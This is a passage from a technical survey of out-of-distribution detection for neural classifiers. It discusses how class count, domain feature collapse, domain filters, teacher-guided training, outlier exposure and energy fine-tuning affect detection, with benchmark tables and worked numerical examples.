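Closeness falls with distance, so the bracket is negative and every additional class reduces D. For Gaussian clouds, A(γ) equals A(0)·exp(−γ²/4), so the effect is easy to compute. The middle column of the table below gives D divided by A(0) for r = 4. The last column gives the FPR95 of an ideal classifier's largest logit in the same model.

| Known classes | Relative score gap | FPR95 |
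|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 100 | −0.80 | 38% |

With 100 classes, the average score is higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, yet the largest logit still separates most of them. The gap in averages exaggerates the problem in this case because a few inputs with very high scores dominate an average of exponentials. At greater distances, the gap understates the problem. For r = 10, the relative gap stays at practically 1 even with 100 classes, but in simulations at that distance with 512 features, Morteza and Li found that FPR95 rose steadily from 10 classes to 100. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size as measured by D.

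Detection declines with more classes because the largest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the largest of a few. For an OOD input with r = 4, each class's weighted sum of features is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. The largest of these sums averages 6 with ten classes and 10 with a hundred, while the sum for the correct class of an ID input averages 16. Classification accuracy falls from 98% to 91% for the same reason. Accuracy and detection can therefore decline together simply because the task has more classes.

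Real features only roughly follow the Gaussian model. Morteza and Li built GEM, a detector that computes this density score using means and a covariance estimated from a network's features. GEM had a lower average FPR95 than the energy score on CIFAR-100 (57.0% versus 73.6%), but a higher one on CIFAR-10 (37.2% versus 33.0%). Its results on both were almost identical to those of the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

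The model's features are fixed in advance, so it also leaves out the main argument for having many classes. A real network that has to distinguish 120 breeds of dog needs features for ears, coats and muzzles that a network trained only on "dog" and "cat" might not need. These features may also distinguish a breed that was not in the training data. The advantage that Müller and Hein found for energy on networks first trained on ImageNet-21k is some evidence for this, though those networks were also trained on more images.

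Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 doesn't settle the question either. Detection is usually worse with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, as the Gaussian model would predict, but CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class (500, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10). A controlled test would use the same images with coarser and finer labels and keep the OOD set fixed.

A classifier can be trained on many classes without putting them all in one softmax. Morteza and Li cite Huang and Li (2021), who found that sorting the known classes into groups can improve detection when there are very many of them. Someone with fine-grained labels could therefore keep them for training and try both grouped and ungrouped scores on held-out classes.

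## What class labels leave out, and how to restore it

Training on class labels makes a network keep the differences between the known classes, but not other differences that may set an unfamiliar input apart. Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure the wrong thing. *Position* (2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a version of their argument and argues for a view of the field rather than proposing a new detector.

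### Which class, or any class?

A logit score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign, not whether any known label fits. A classifier can be confident in its label for an input that fits none of the known labels, or unsure which label to assign to an input that does fit one.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. The classifier may reasonably divide its probability among those classes, even though the picture is familiar. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out such pictures and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from new classes. Logit scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 60%. A classifier can also give a known class high probability when the image shows something new. On the "striped" category of Textures, logit scores did about as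 well as guessing, perhaps because ImageNet includes zebras and other striped animals.

Their evidence from text is less convincing. They took BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on a second dataset, SNLI. The uncertainty scores had an FPR95 above 95%. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so a detector for new classes ought to accept its examples.

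Bayesian methods instead try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the training set grows, but unfamiliar inputs don't become rarer. Li and colleagues fitted an approximately Bayesian last layer to pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier.

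Even an exact model of the training density can detect OOD inputs less well than a wrong one. In an example from the same paper, ID inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs come from the same distribution shifted to mean 2. Ranking inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong density, centred far below zero, gives 92.1%, because it ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and the OOD numbers happen to be larger. The ideal score is the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and ID data alone provide no information about p(x | OOD).

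### A dog among cats, aeroplanes and trucks

Feature scores can also fail for the more basic reason that the features lack the information needed to detect an outlier. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and showed it dogs. The classifier was 95% accurate on its own classes, but the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Almost any sign of an animal is enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs share most of those signs. Logit scores can't recover the missing information either.

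Li and colleagues measured such overlap on ImageNet by training a linear probe, which they called an oracle, on both ID and OOD features. They tested it on fresh images and treated its remaining error, 100% minus its AUROC, as irreducible. That goes slightly too far, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. The error also depends on the network's features and could disappear if the network learned different ones.

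A second source of error remained even where the features did contain the difference. Most directions in feature space are irrelevant to any particular kind of OOD image, but they still add to the distance. Li and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on ID and OOD features together and kept whichever number of components worked best. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But for one network, a small transformer, the components that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. So someone who doesn't know what the OOD images will look like can't choose the right components in advance.

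Larger networks improve detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, up to the largest version of DINOv2, a family of networks that learn without labels from a very large and varied image collection. Even with that model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%. The best of six standard scores performed worse than the oracle at every model size.

### What the argument leaves standing

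A score that doesn't measure the right quantity can still be useful if it usually correlates with that quantity. New classes often do produce weak evidence for the known ones, and Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks. Their dog experiment is also a hard case, because the classifier had only one class of animal to learn and the new class was the one most like it. A labelled classifier averaged an AUROC of 85.3% in the experiments described earlier, where the held-out CIFAR-10 classes were chosen at random.

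Detectors that learn only from known classes seem to work even better in some restricted settings. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, trained 20 document classifiers, each with one class of document removed from the training data. The Mahalanobis score detected the missing class with an average AUROC of 94% for memos, 91% for forms, 88% for résumés and 86% for scientific documents.

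The same experiments also support Li and colleagues. A linear classifier trained with labelled examples of the missing class reached between 96% and 99%, so the detectors didn't use all the available information. In a similar test on newsgroup posts, every ordinary detector did little better than guessing on posts about Mac hardware (51% to 60%), while the linear classifier with labelled examples reached 88%. It's hard to know beforehand whether a new class will behave like the memos or like the Mac posts.

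Li and colleagues recommend extensive pretraining on many classes for those who use a classifier. They also consider adding an "anything else" class, which requires representative examples of unfamiliar inputs and belongs with the methods in the next section.

### Cues that every class shares

An out-of-distribution input may be hard to detect because it resembles the training images, as a dog resembles a cat. Classifiers can also miss inputs that resemble none of their training images, mostly when the training data come from a single domain, where all classes share one visual context. In stained tissue slides, for instance, the stain, magnification and texture are much the same whether the tissue is healthy or diseased. These cues would help a detector reject a photograph of a house number, but the classifier can't use them to tell healthy tissue from diseased.

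Suppose two numbers describe each slide: a cell pattern, which is +1 for a tumour and −1 for healthy tissue, and a pinkness, which is about 5 for every slide. A simple network computes the feature

z = a · pattern + b · pinkness

With equal numbers of tumours and healthy slides, b does not help separate them, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Once b is zero, a grey house number whose shapes give a pattern of +1 has the same feature as a tumour. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, derive a general form of this result for linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights.

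ImageNet is different because context varies between its classes. Water in the background is evidence for a fish and against a sofa, so a classifier benefits from keeping information about the background. This may be why the usual benchmarks rarely show the problem.

An earlier paper, *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), gives a theorem that is meant to cover deep networks too. It divides an image into class features and domain features that are independent of each other, and proves that the best representation under the information bottleneck contains no information about the domain features. The argument is the label-blindness theorem with the roles exchanged, since the labels now define the task and the network discards the shared context. It relies on the same disputed assumption that a network learns to compress its inputs during training.

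The theorem also covers only information measured on the training domain, so a network that ignores small variations in stain might still respond strongly to an image with no stain at all. In the linear example, a weight of zero removes the cue for every possible input, but a deep network may not remove it so completely. Experiments are needed to measure how much information about the domain remains.

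### Colon tissue against everything else

*Domain Feature Collapse* tests eleven single-domain datasets, including satellite images, playing cards, food and yoga poses. For each one, the researchers ran the adjacent OOD test with about a third of the classes held out, and repeated the test for five random choices of held-out classes. They also tested the detector on eight outside collections, including chest X-rays and MNIST's handwritten digits.

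The table gives FPR95, in percent, for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on colon tissue. OOD images are the positives, as in OpenOOD.

| Score | Held-out tissue | Chest X-rays | MNIST | Textures | Average of all eight outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.1 | 3.3 | 38.2 | 96.1 | 53.0 |
| Energy | 61.0 | 3.1 | 41.1 | 98.5 | 70.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.8 | 16.7 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
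| Nearest neighbours | 40.0 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

To catch 95% of the outside images, a detector using energy would have to flag 70.7% of the familiar tissue on average. On Textures its FPR95 is worse than the 95% that guessing would give. (The paper's abstract reports 53% for MNIST. The table shows that this is the MSP average over all eight sets, and that neither MSP nor energy is that bad on MNIST alone.)

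Energy's failure is severe but uneven. It separates chest X-rays from colon tissue almost perfectly, and its average AUROC on the outside sets is 86.7%, so the network has not lost all information about the domain. The Mahalanobis score, computed from the same network's features, has an average FPR95 of 12.5%. A large part of energy's failure must therefore arise in the step from features to logits.

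### Effective rank and the suppressed directions

*Beyond the Class Subspace* describes the problem geometrically and calls it domain-sensitivity collapse. Training features vary both between class averages and within each class. With C classes, the differences between averages span at most C − 1 directions. If training nearly eliminates the variation within classes, almost all the remaining variation lies in those few directions, even though a ResNet-50's feature vectors have 2,048 dimensions.

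Effective rank measures how many directions the variation really uses. If direction i accounts for a share sᵢ of the total variance, then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ sᵢ log sᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 2.6, because most of the variance lies along one direction. For the colon classifier, which had six training classes, the effective rank was 5.2. Differences within the classes made up only 0.9% of the variance.

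Energy fails here because the last layer's weights lie almost entirely in the class directions. If an outside image has the same class features as a tissue image but differs by 2 in a suppressed direction, and the weights in that direction can change the logits by at most 0.01 per unit, then the logits change by at most 0.02. Energy changes by no more than the logits do, because its gradient with respect to them is, up to sign, the vector of softmax probabilities, whose length is at most 1. MSP has a similar limit.

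The Mahalanobis score should work better, since it divides the squared difference in each direction by the variance in that direction. If the variance in the suppressed direction is 0.01, a difference of 2 contributes 2²/0.01 = 400 to the distance. Implementations often add a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.1, the contribution is still about 36. But if the network has suppressed the direction for outside images too, so that they differ by only 0.1, the contribution falls to about 0.09. Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance doesn't amplify differences in low-variance directions, so it works only if the outside features differ noticeably.

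The theorem about distances therefore requires that outside images look like familiar ones in the class directions and vary little in all the others. Yang and colleagues tested the second condition and found that outside images had more of their features in the suppressed directions than familiar images did, in 28 of 30 tests on the six most collapsed datasets. A weak signal seems to survive there, which would explain why the Mahalanobis score can use it while energy largely can't.

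However, effective rank is a poor predictor of how badly a detector will do. The next table, from the same paper, gives average FPR95 on the outside sets, again for ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 70.7 | 12.7 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 79.2 | 3.7 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 50.1 | 13.7 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
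| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 52.2 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 35.0 | 14.5 |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 70.6 | 46.5 |

The first six datasets have an effective rank close to their number of classes, yet the energy score's FPR95 on them ranges from 15.8% to 79.2%. The rock classifier has by far the highest rank and is still among the worst detectors. It was trained on only 1,245 images and classified known rocks with 67% accuracy, so it may not have learned good features. Collapse is probably one of several causes of failure.

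### What pretraining gives and fine-tuning takes away

All of these networks started from weights trained on much more varied images, so they began with useful information about context. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new task, can remove it. The cleanest evidence is a comparison in *Domain Feature Collapse* that tests the same small DINOv2 network twice, once with its original weights frozen and once after fine-tuning with labels, using nearest-neighbour distances as the score both times. The averages from this comparison leave out the rock dataset.

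| DINOv2 features | FPR95, held-out classes | FPR95, outside sets |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.9% | 25.4% |

The frozen network detects images from outside the domain almost perfectly but does very badly on new classes from within it. Fine-tuning improves detection of the new classes but worsens detection of the outside images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that effective rank falls during fine-tuning while FPR95 tends to rise, even though the network starts with rich features.

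The choice of score also matters for frozen features. On colon tissue, the Mahalanobis score on frozen DINOv2 features had an AUROC of 28.6% for held-out classes, so it usually rated new tissue as more familiar than known tissue. Nearest-neighbour distances in the same features reached 73.0%, so the features contain some information about tissue types that the Mahalanobis score doesn't use well.

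Like CLIPN, DINOv2 may have learned from images similar to those in the outside test sets. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays partly because they expected them to be unfamiliar to DINOv2. Its frozen features separated the X-rays from colon tissue with an FPR95 of 0.1%. This is encouraging, though X-rays were also the easiest outside set for the energy score to detect.

### A filter for the domain

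If frozen features detect a change of domain and fine-tuned features are better at detecting new classes, a system can use both in turn. The domain filter in *Domain Feature Collapse* works as follows.

1. Run every training image through the frozen DINOv2 network and store its features.
2. For each training image, measure the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour among the stored features.
3. Set the domain threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
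4. For a new image, compute the same distance. If it exceeds the threshold, flag the image as coming from outside the domain.
5. Otherwise, run the image through the fine-tuned classifier, compute an ordinary score from its logits or features, and compare that with a second threshold.

With nearest neighbours as the second score, the filter lowered a ResNet-50's average FPR95 on outside sets from 25.8% to 2.5%, but on held-out classes it only fell from 64.4% to 64.3%. With ReAct, the average on outside sets fell from 47.7% to 4.1%.

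With the Mahalanobis score it fell only from 16.2% to 11.8%, although the first-stage filter was the same. Rejecting the same images should help every score about equally, so the difference may come from how the evaluation ranks images the filter has already flagged.

The filter requires a second network and a neighbour search for each image, and it flags about 1% of familiar images by design. If the second threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, the two stages together may reject up to 6% of them. The method needs no outside images in principle, but the researchers used Tiny ImageNet to choose settings such as the number of neighbours. Tiny ImageNet was also one of the outside test sets, though the results on colon tissue are just as good with the others.

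### The rock exception

On the rock dataset, the filter only reduced FPR95 on outside sets from 61.8% to 52.5%. Most of the pictures are close-ups of minerals, but some show rock formations in a landscape, and one labelled as marble appears to show a kitchen worktop. These atypical pictures lie far from the rest in DINOv2's feature space and raised the domain threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue, so the filter accepted many images unrelated to rocks.

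With 1,245 training images, about a dozen unusual ones can determine the 99th percentile. Moving the threshold to the 98th percentile lowered FPR95 from 52.5% to 27.9%, but it also flagged about 2% of familiar images instead of 1%.

The frozen features are not the problem, since their nearest-neighbour distances, used alone with no fixed domain threshold, had an FPR95 of 6.6% on the outside sets. Before setting the threshold, it would make sense to look at the training images with the largest distances and remove any that don't belong. If they do belong, the data may not come from one domain.

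Yang and colleagues left rocks out of their averages for this reason. Including them would raise the nearest-neighbour average from 25.8% to about 29% without the filter, and from 2.5% to about 7% with it. The filter would still help a great deal, but the reported 2.5% is an average over datasets that suit it.

### Teacher-guided training

The filter leaves the classifier unchanged, but *Beyond the Class Subspace* changes how the classifier is trained so that one network keeps both kinds of information. It uses a frozen DINOv2 network as the teacher and the classifier as the student.

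1. Run the training images through the teacher to get features u(x). Compute their overall mean μ and the mean for each class.
2. Find the directions that lead from μ to the class means, and let P be the projection onto them.
3. Remove those directions from each image's teacher features:

r(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ)

4. Attach a small extra network h to the student's features z(x), and train it to predict the direction of r(x). The full loss is

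L = cross-entropy + λ · average of [1 − cos(h(z(x)), r(x))]

5. After training, discard the teacher and h. The student then works like any other classifier, with any post-hoc score.

Suppose the teacher has two features, and the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The overall mean is (0, 0), and the first feature is the class direction. An image with teacher features (1.3, 0.4) has the remainder (0, 0.4). Cross-entropy alone would let the student ignore the second feature, but now the student has to keep enough information to predict it.

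Step 3 subtracts μ, which includes any cue that all images share exactly, such as being a tissue slide. The student learns to preserve variation within the domain, in stain or lighting for example, rather than to recognise the domain itself. This apparently also makes it respond more to images from outside the domain.

For a ResNet-50 with λ = 1, average FPR95 on the outside sets fell from 35.0% to 22.7% with nearest neighbours and from 52.7% to 41.7% with energy. The paper's summary reports a fall from 25.6% to 13.9% for the Mahalanobis score, but its figures for the eight datasets average 22.5% before and 15.6% after. Accuracy on the known classes rose by nearly eight points for rocks and five for food, but fell by four for yoga poses.

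The averages hide large differences between datasets. Energy's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 25.8% on colon tissue but rose from 15.8% to 53.7% on clothing. The gains also don't closely follow effective rank, which even fell for waste. On yoga poses, the rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but nearest-neighbour FPR95 improved by less than six points. On satellite images, the rank rose only from 8.1 to 15.9, and FPR95 improved by almost 27 points.

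The best value of λ depends on the score. On satellite images, the energy score's FPR95 was 21.3% at λ = 0.5, 10.3% at λ = 1 and 23.1% at λ = 1.5, while ReAct kept improving up to λ = 2. Choosing λ well therefore requires some unfamiliar images to test on. The method also helps less when the student is a DINOv2 network. In that case, nearest-neighbour FPR95 fell only from 31.9% to 30.0%, perhaps because the teacher added little.

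The two papers use mostly the same datasets and start from nearly the same results, so their repairs are directly comparable. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, on the outside sets for nearest neighbours with a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | No repair | Domain filter | Teacher-guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 13.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Kidney tissue | 31.5 | 0.4 | 17.9 |
| Satellite images | 31.4 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
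| Clothing | 14.9 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Food | 62.8 | 2.3 | 50.5 |
| Yoga poses | 33.9 | 11.4 | 28.3 |
| Waste | 31.8 | 2.1 | 29.2 |
| Rocks | 60.4 | 52.5 | 40.4 |

The filter is better on every dataset except rocks, often by a wide margin. Teacher-guided training makes more sense when the deployed system has no room for a second network, or when the training images are too varied for a reliable domain threshold.

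Neither repair helps much with new classes within the domain. Teacher-guided training lowered FPR95 on held-out classes from 70.3% to 68.4% with nearest neighbours and from 73.9% to 67.5% with energy, and even the best results stayed near 60%. Yang and colleagues consider this part of the problem largely unsolved. A pathology system with a domain filter could reliably reject a chest X-ray sent by mistake, but it would still often miss an unfamiliar disease in a properly prepared slide, or else flag a large share of the slides showing familiar diseases.

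## Training with examples of outliers

A classifier can also learn from examples of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody can collect in advance every input that a deployed system will receive, so researchers use substitutes, usually a large and varied set of images that show none of the known classes. The substitutes don't need class labels.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, a method from 2018, adds a second term to cross-entropy. The new term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier:

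L = average over ID images of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x)]

K is the number of known classes, y is the correct class, and λ is the weight of the outlier term, often 0.5 or 1. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier assigns a picture of an aeroplane probabilities of 95% for cat and 5% for dog. The outlier term is −½(log 0.95 + log 0.05) = 1.52. It has its minimum, 0.69, when both probabilities are 50%. After training, the detector uses MSP as its score.

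The outlier term can also be written as −E(x) minus the average logit. Ordinary training tends to keep the average logit near zero, and when it does, lowering the term raises the energy of the outliers.

### Energy fine-tuning with two margins

Liu and colleagues proposed to control the energy directly. They take a trained classifier and continue training it for ten passes through the ID data with the loss

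L = cross-entropy + 0.1 · L_energy

L_energy = average over ID images of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)]² + average over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x))]²

Each part of L_energy is a squared hinge, which is zero on one side of a margin and grows with the square of the distance on the other. For CIFAR-10, m_in is −23 and m_out is −5. An ID image therefore adds to the loss only if its energy is above −23, and an outlier only if its energy is below −5.

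The CIFAR-10 image and the house number from the earlier comparison of MSP and energy had energies of −11.19 and −7.11. If the house number were a training outlier, the penalties would be

- ID image: (−11.19 + 23)² = 11.81² = 139.5
- outlier: (−5 + 7.11)² = 2.11² = 4.5

With the weight of 0.1, the two penalties add 13.9 and 0.45 to the loss. Adding 11.81 to all ten logits of the ID image would remove the first penalty, and subtracting 2.11 from all ten logits of the outlier would remove the second. Neither change affects any class probability, so the energy term can set the overall level of the logits without changing the cross-entropy.

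The paper's main text swaps the candidate margins, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and values from −15 to −27 for m_out. According to its appendix, the values that worked best were an m_in of −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with an m_out of −5 for both. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023) used the same settings in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*. With the margins swapped, both images in the example would have a penalty of zero, so training would do nothing to separate them.

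### The results from 2020, and what became of them

Liu and colleagues compared the two losses using the same network and outliers. The table gives average FPR95, in percent, over six OOD test sets.

| ID data | Energy, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.01 | 8.53 | 3.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60 | 58.10 | 47.55 |
| SVHN | 13.83 | 4.03 | 2.45 |

The improvement over post-hoc energy was very large on CIFAR-10, and the classifier's error on known classes stayed close to 5%. On CIFAR-100, the improvement depended heavily on the test set. FPR95 fell from 85.8% to 29.0% on SVHN, but only from 81.0% to 67.2% on iSUN, where the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 26.1% without retraining the classifier. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

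The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web that is also the source of both CIFAR datasets. Liu and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their outliers, but the rest still had much the same origin as the ID data. The collection's creators later withdrew it because other researchers had found offensive images in it.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the comparison with OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, in place of Tiny Images. Energy fine-tuning no longer had the lead it had in 2020. Averaged over seven test sets, its FPR95 was 18.6% for CIFAR-10 and 35.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% and 35.0% for outlier exposure. The comparison slightly favours outlier exposure, because its models were trained from scratch for 100 passes while the energy model was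 fine-tuned for ten. But the two methods were also close when they tested the original published models, trained with Tiny Images, on a similar group of test sets. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 9.0% for energy and 8.3% for outlier exposure.

### A binary classifier in disguise

The similar results have a theoretical explanation. Let p be the probability that an image x is ID rather than an outlier, when training draws equally from both. If the energy lies between the two margins, the expected penalty at x is

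p · (E − m_in)² + (1 − p) · (m_out − E)²

Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives

E = p · m_in + (1 − p) · m_out

With margins of −23 and −5, the energy that minimizes the loss is −21.2 for an image whose probability p of being ID rather than an outlier is 0.9, −14 for p = 0.5 and −6.8 for p = 0.1. This energy falls linearly as p rises, so it ranks images from most to least likely ID exactly as p does. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that, at the optimum, energy fine-tuning is equivalent to training a binary classifier to tell ID images from the chosen outliers.

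The value of p depends on how common images like x are in the ID data relative to the outliers. An ideal detector would replace the outliers with the inputs it will receive in use, so choosing a set of outliers means guessing what those inputs will be. Like post-hoc energy, fine-tuned energy doesn't measure the density of the training data. It would only if the outliers were uniform random noise, which makes a poor training set. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from noise, and it did so perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other test sets was 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

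Outlier exposure has a different optimum, because its score also depends on how sure the classifier is about the class:

S(x) = 1/K + p · (maxₖ p(k | x, ID) − 1/K)

An image gets a high score only if it looks ID and clearly belongs to one class. Bitterwolf and colleagues show the drawback with one-euro coins. One side is the same in every country, and the other has a national design. A classifier that names the issuing country should give every country the same probability when it sees the common side. Outlier exposure with poker chips as outliers trains it to give those same equal probabilities for a chip, so its score can't separate the common side of a coin from a chip, although a binary classifier could do so easily.

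These results describe a network that has unlimited data and reaches the lowest possible loss. Real networks finish with a loss well above that minimum, and what they learn along the way depends on the other tasks they are trained on.

### Are labels still necessary?

The optimal energy depends only on p, which does not depend on how the ID images are divided into classes. In principle, a detector trained with outliers therefore needs no class labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested how far this holds for real networks.

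One experiment compared two binary classifiers, both trained with OpenImages as outliers. The first was trained on its own, without class labels, while the second shared all its layers except the last with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Sharing lowered the average FPR95 of the binary output from 23.5% to 19.6% and raised its AUROC on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, from 58.6% to 68.3%. The class labels evidently shaped features that were useful for detection.

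But an ordinary classifier trained with labels and no outliers had an AUROC of 89.6% on the same near-OOD set. For new classes that resemble the known ones, the CIFAR-10 labels helped far more than nine million outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend multiplying p by the largest class probability, which uses both sources of information. This score had an average FPR95 of 16.0%, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 89.7%, almost the same as without outliers.

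In another experiment, they removed 90% of the labels from CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure could use only the 5,000 images that still had labels. The shared network learned classes from those images, but its binary output learned from all 50,000 ID images. Average FPR95 was 28.4% for the binary output and 86.4% for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 54.9% and 80.4%.

This is a strong argument for using unlabelled ID images, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of labels than it seems. The outlier exposure model was trained on a tenth as many ID images, so the amount of data differed as well as the method. Energy fine-tuning wasn't tested in the experiment, but its ID penalty doesn't use labels either, so it could also train on the unlabelled images.

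Missing labels had a clearer effect within the shared network, whose FPR95 rose from 19.6% with all the labels to 28.4% with a tenth of them. The binary classifier did better than that, at 23.5%, even though it used no labels. Training went through the shared network's few labelled images about a thousand times, so its features may have overfitted to them.

### Which outliers to choose

The source of the outliers can matter more than the loss. The next table gives AUROC, in percent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with each of the two outlier collections and tested on CIFAR-100.

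| Detector | OpenImages | Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP, no outliers | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.0 | 94.8 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 76.9 | 93.8 |
| Binary output of the shared network | 68.3 | 94.8 |

The two ordinary classifiers differ slightly because the OpenImages experiments altered the training images more. With Tiny Images, every method that learns from outliers improves on the ordinary classifier by at least six points. With OpenImages, outlier exposure barely changes the result, and energy fine-tuning makes it much worse. CIFAR-100 was drawn from Tiny Images, so training with Tiny Images shows the network images similar to those in the test, even when the test images themselves have been removed.

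Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest using a very large set of natural images with varied content as outliers. They also warn against processing differences that reveal which training set an image came from. For example, if the outliers are shrunk with a different resizing method from the ID images, the network can learn to recognise the resizing. It then separates the training sets perfectly but learns nothing useful for other inputs.

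Outliers that are too easy to recognise have a similar effect. When SVHN's house numbers were the training outliers for CIFAR-10, the shared network's binary output accepted no house numbers, but its FPR95 on seven other test sets averaged 73%, compared with about 66% for an ordinary classifier with MSP.

### Outliers that crowd around a few classes

Even a varied collection of outliers may resemble some known classes much more than others. Choi and colleagues found that a trained classifier assigns most outliers to a few of its classes. Their balanced energy loss gives more weight to the outliers assigned to those classes.

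1. Run the outliers through the trained classifier and record the share qₖ that it assigns to each class k.
2. For each outlier, compute Z(x) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · qₖ, which is large if the classifier favours a class that attracts many outliers. (An exponent on qₖ can strengthen or weaken the differences between classes.)
3. Replace the outlier penalty in energy fine-tuning with

Z(x) · [max(0, m_out + α · Z(x) − E(x))]²

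The constant α sets how far the margin moves. The paper prints the difference inside the brackets with its sign reversed, which would lower the energy of outliers. The version here follows the original energy loss.

Suppose a classifier assigns 70%, 20% and 10% of the outliers to its three classes. An outlier with class probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has Z = 0.645, and one with 5%, 5% and 90% has Z = 0.135. With α = 10 and m_out = −5, their margins become 1.45 and −3.65. If both outliers have an energy of −6, their penalties are 35.8 and 0.7, whereas the original loss would penalize each by 1.

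The method helps most when the ID classes are also uneven. Choi and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 100 times as many training images as its smallest. The balanced loss reduced average FPR95 from 33.8% with the original energy loss to 30.6%, and raised accuracy from 74.5% to 76.2%. As a check, they reversed the weights to favour the outliers in uncommon classes, and FPR95 rose to 39.8%. On the ordinary CIFAR-10, the balanced loss barely changed FPR95, which was 14.8% with the original loss and 14.5% with the balanced one.

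That 14.8% is higher than the 3.32% that Liu and colleagues reported for energy fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues used a different network and only 30,000 outliers, and their test sets also included CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are harder to tell from CIFAR-10 than house numbers or textures are.

### Manufactured outliers

Researchers can also make outliers. For street scenes, Choi and colleagues cut objects out of one photo collection and pasted them into pictures of roads, so that the network could learn to flag individual pixels. Replacing the energy loss in an existing detector with the balanced version lowered FPR95 from 7.6% to 3.8% on a test of unexpected objects on the road. Pasting works well here because researchers can easily imagine the failure, which is an object in the road that doesn't belong there.

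Artificial outliers are harder to design for whole images. One simple method randomly changes 10% of the pixels in each training image. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary classifier to separate CIFAR-10 images from these altered copies. It recognised uniform noise perfectly, but its AUROC on every other test set was between 44% and 66%. The network had presumably learned to spot altered pixels, which real photographs of new objects don't have.

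More elaborate methods generate images of imaginary classes close to the known ones, or search a large collection for the outliers that are hardest for the current network. ATOM, from 2021, does such a search and then slightly alters the chosen images to make them harder still. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests with Tiny Images, ATOM had an average FPR95 of 7.8% on CIFAR-10, against 8.3% for outlier exposure. But with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, ATOM did worse, at 89.8% against 79.8%. The two methods used different networks, so small differences mean little, but these results give no evidence that harder outliers solve the near-OOD problem.

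### Larger benchmarks

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that outlier exposure was the best method on the usual small benchmarks, with close to perfect results. It performed poorly on larger benchmarks based on ImageNet, while simple scores such as the maximum logit still did well. They attribute much of its success on the small benchmarks to training outliers that lay close to the test outliers in feature space. For a dataset as broad as ImageNet, it is difficult to find training outliers that cover what might appear at test time.

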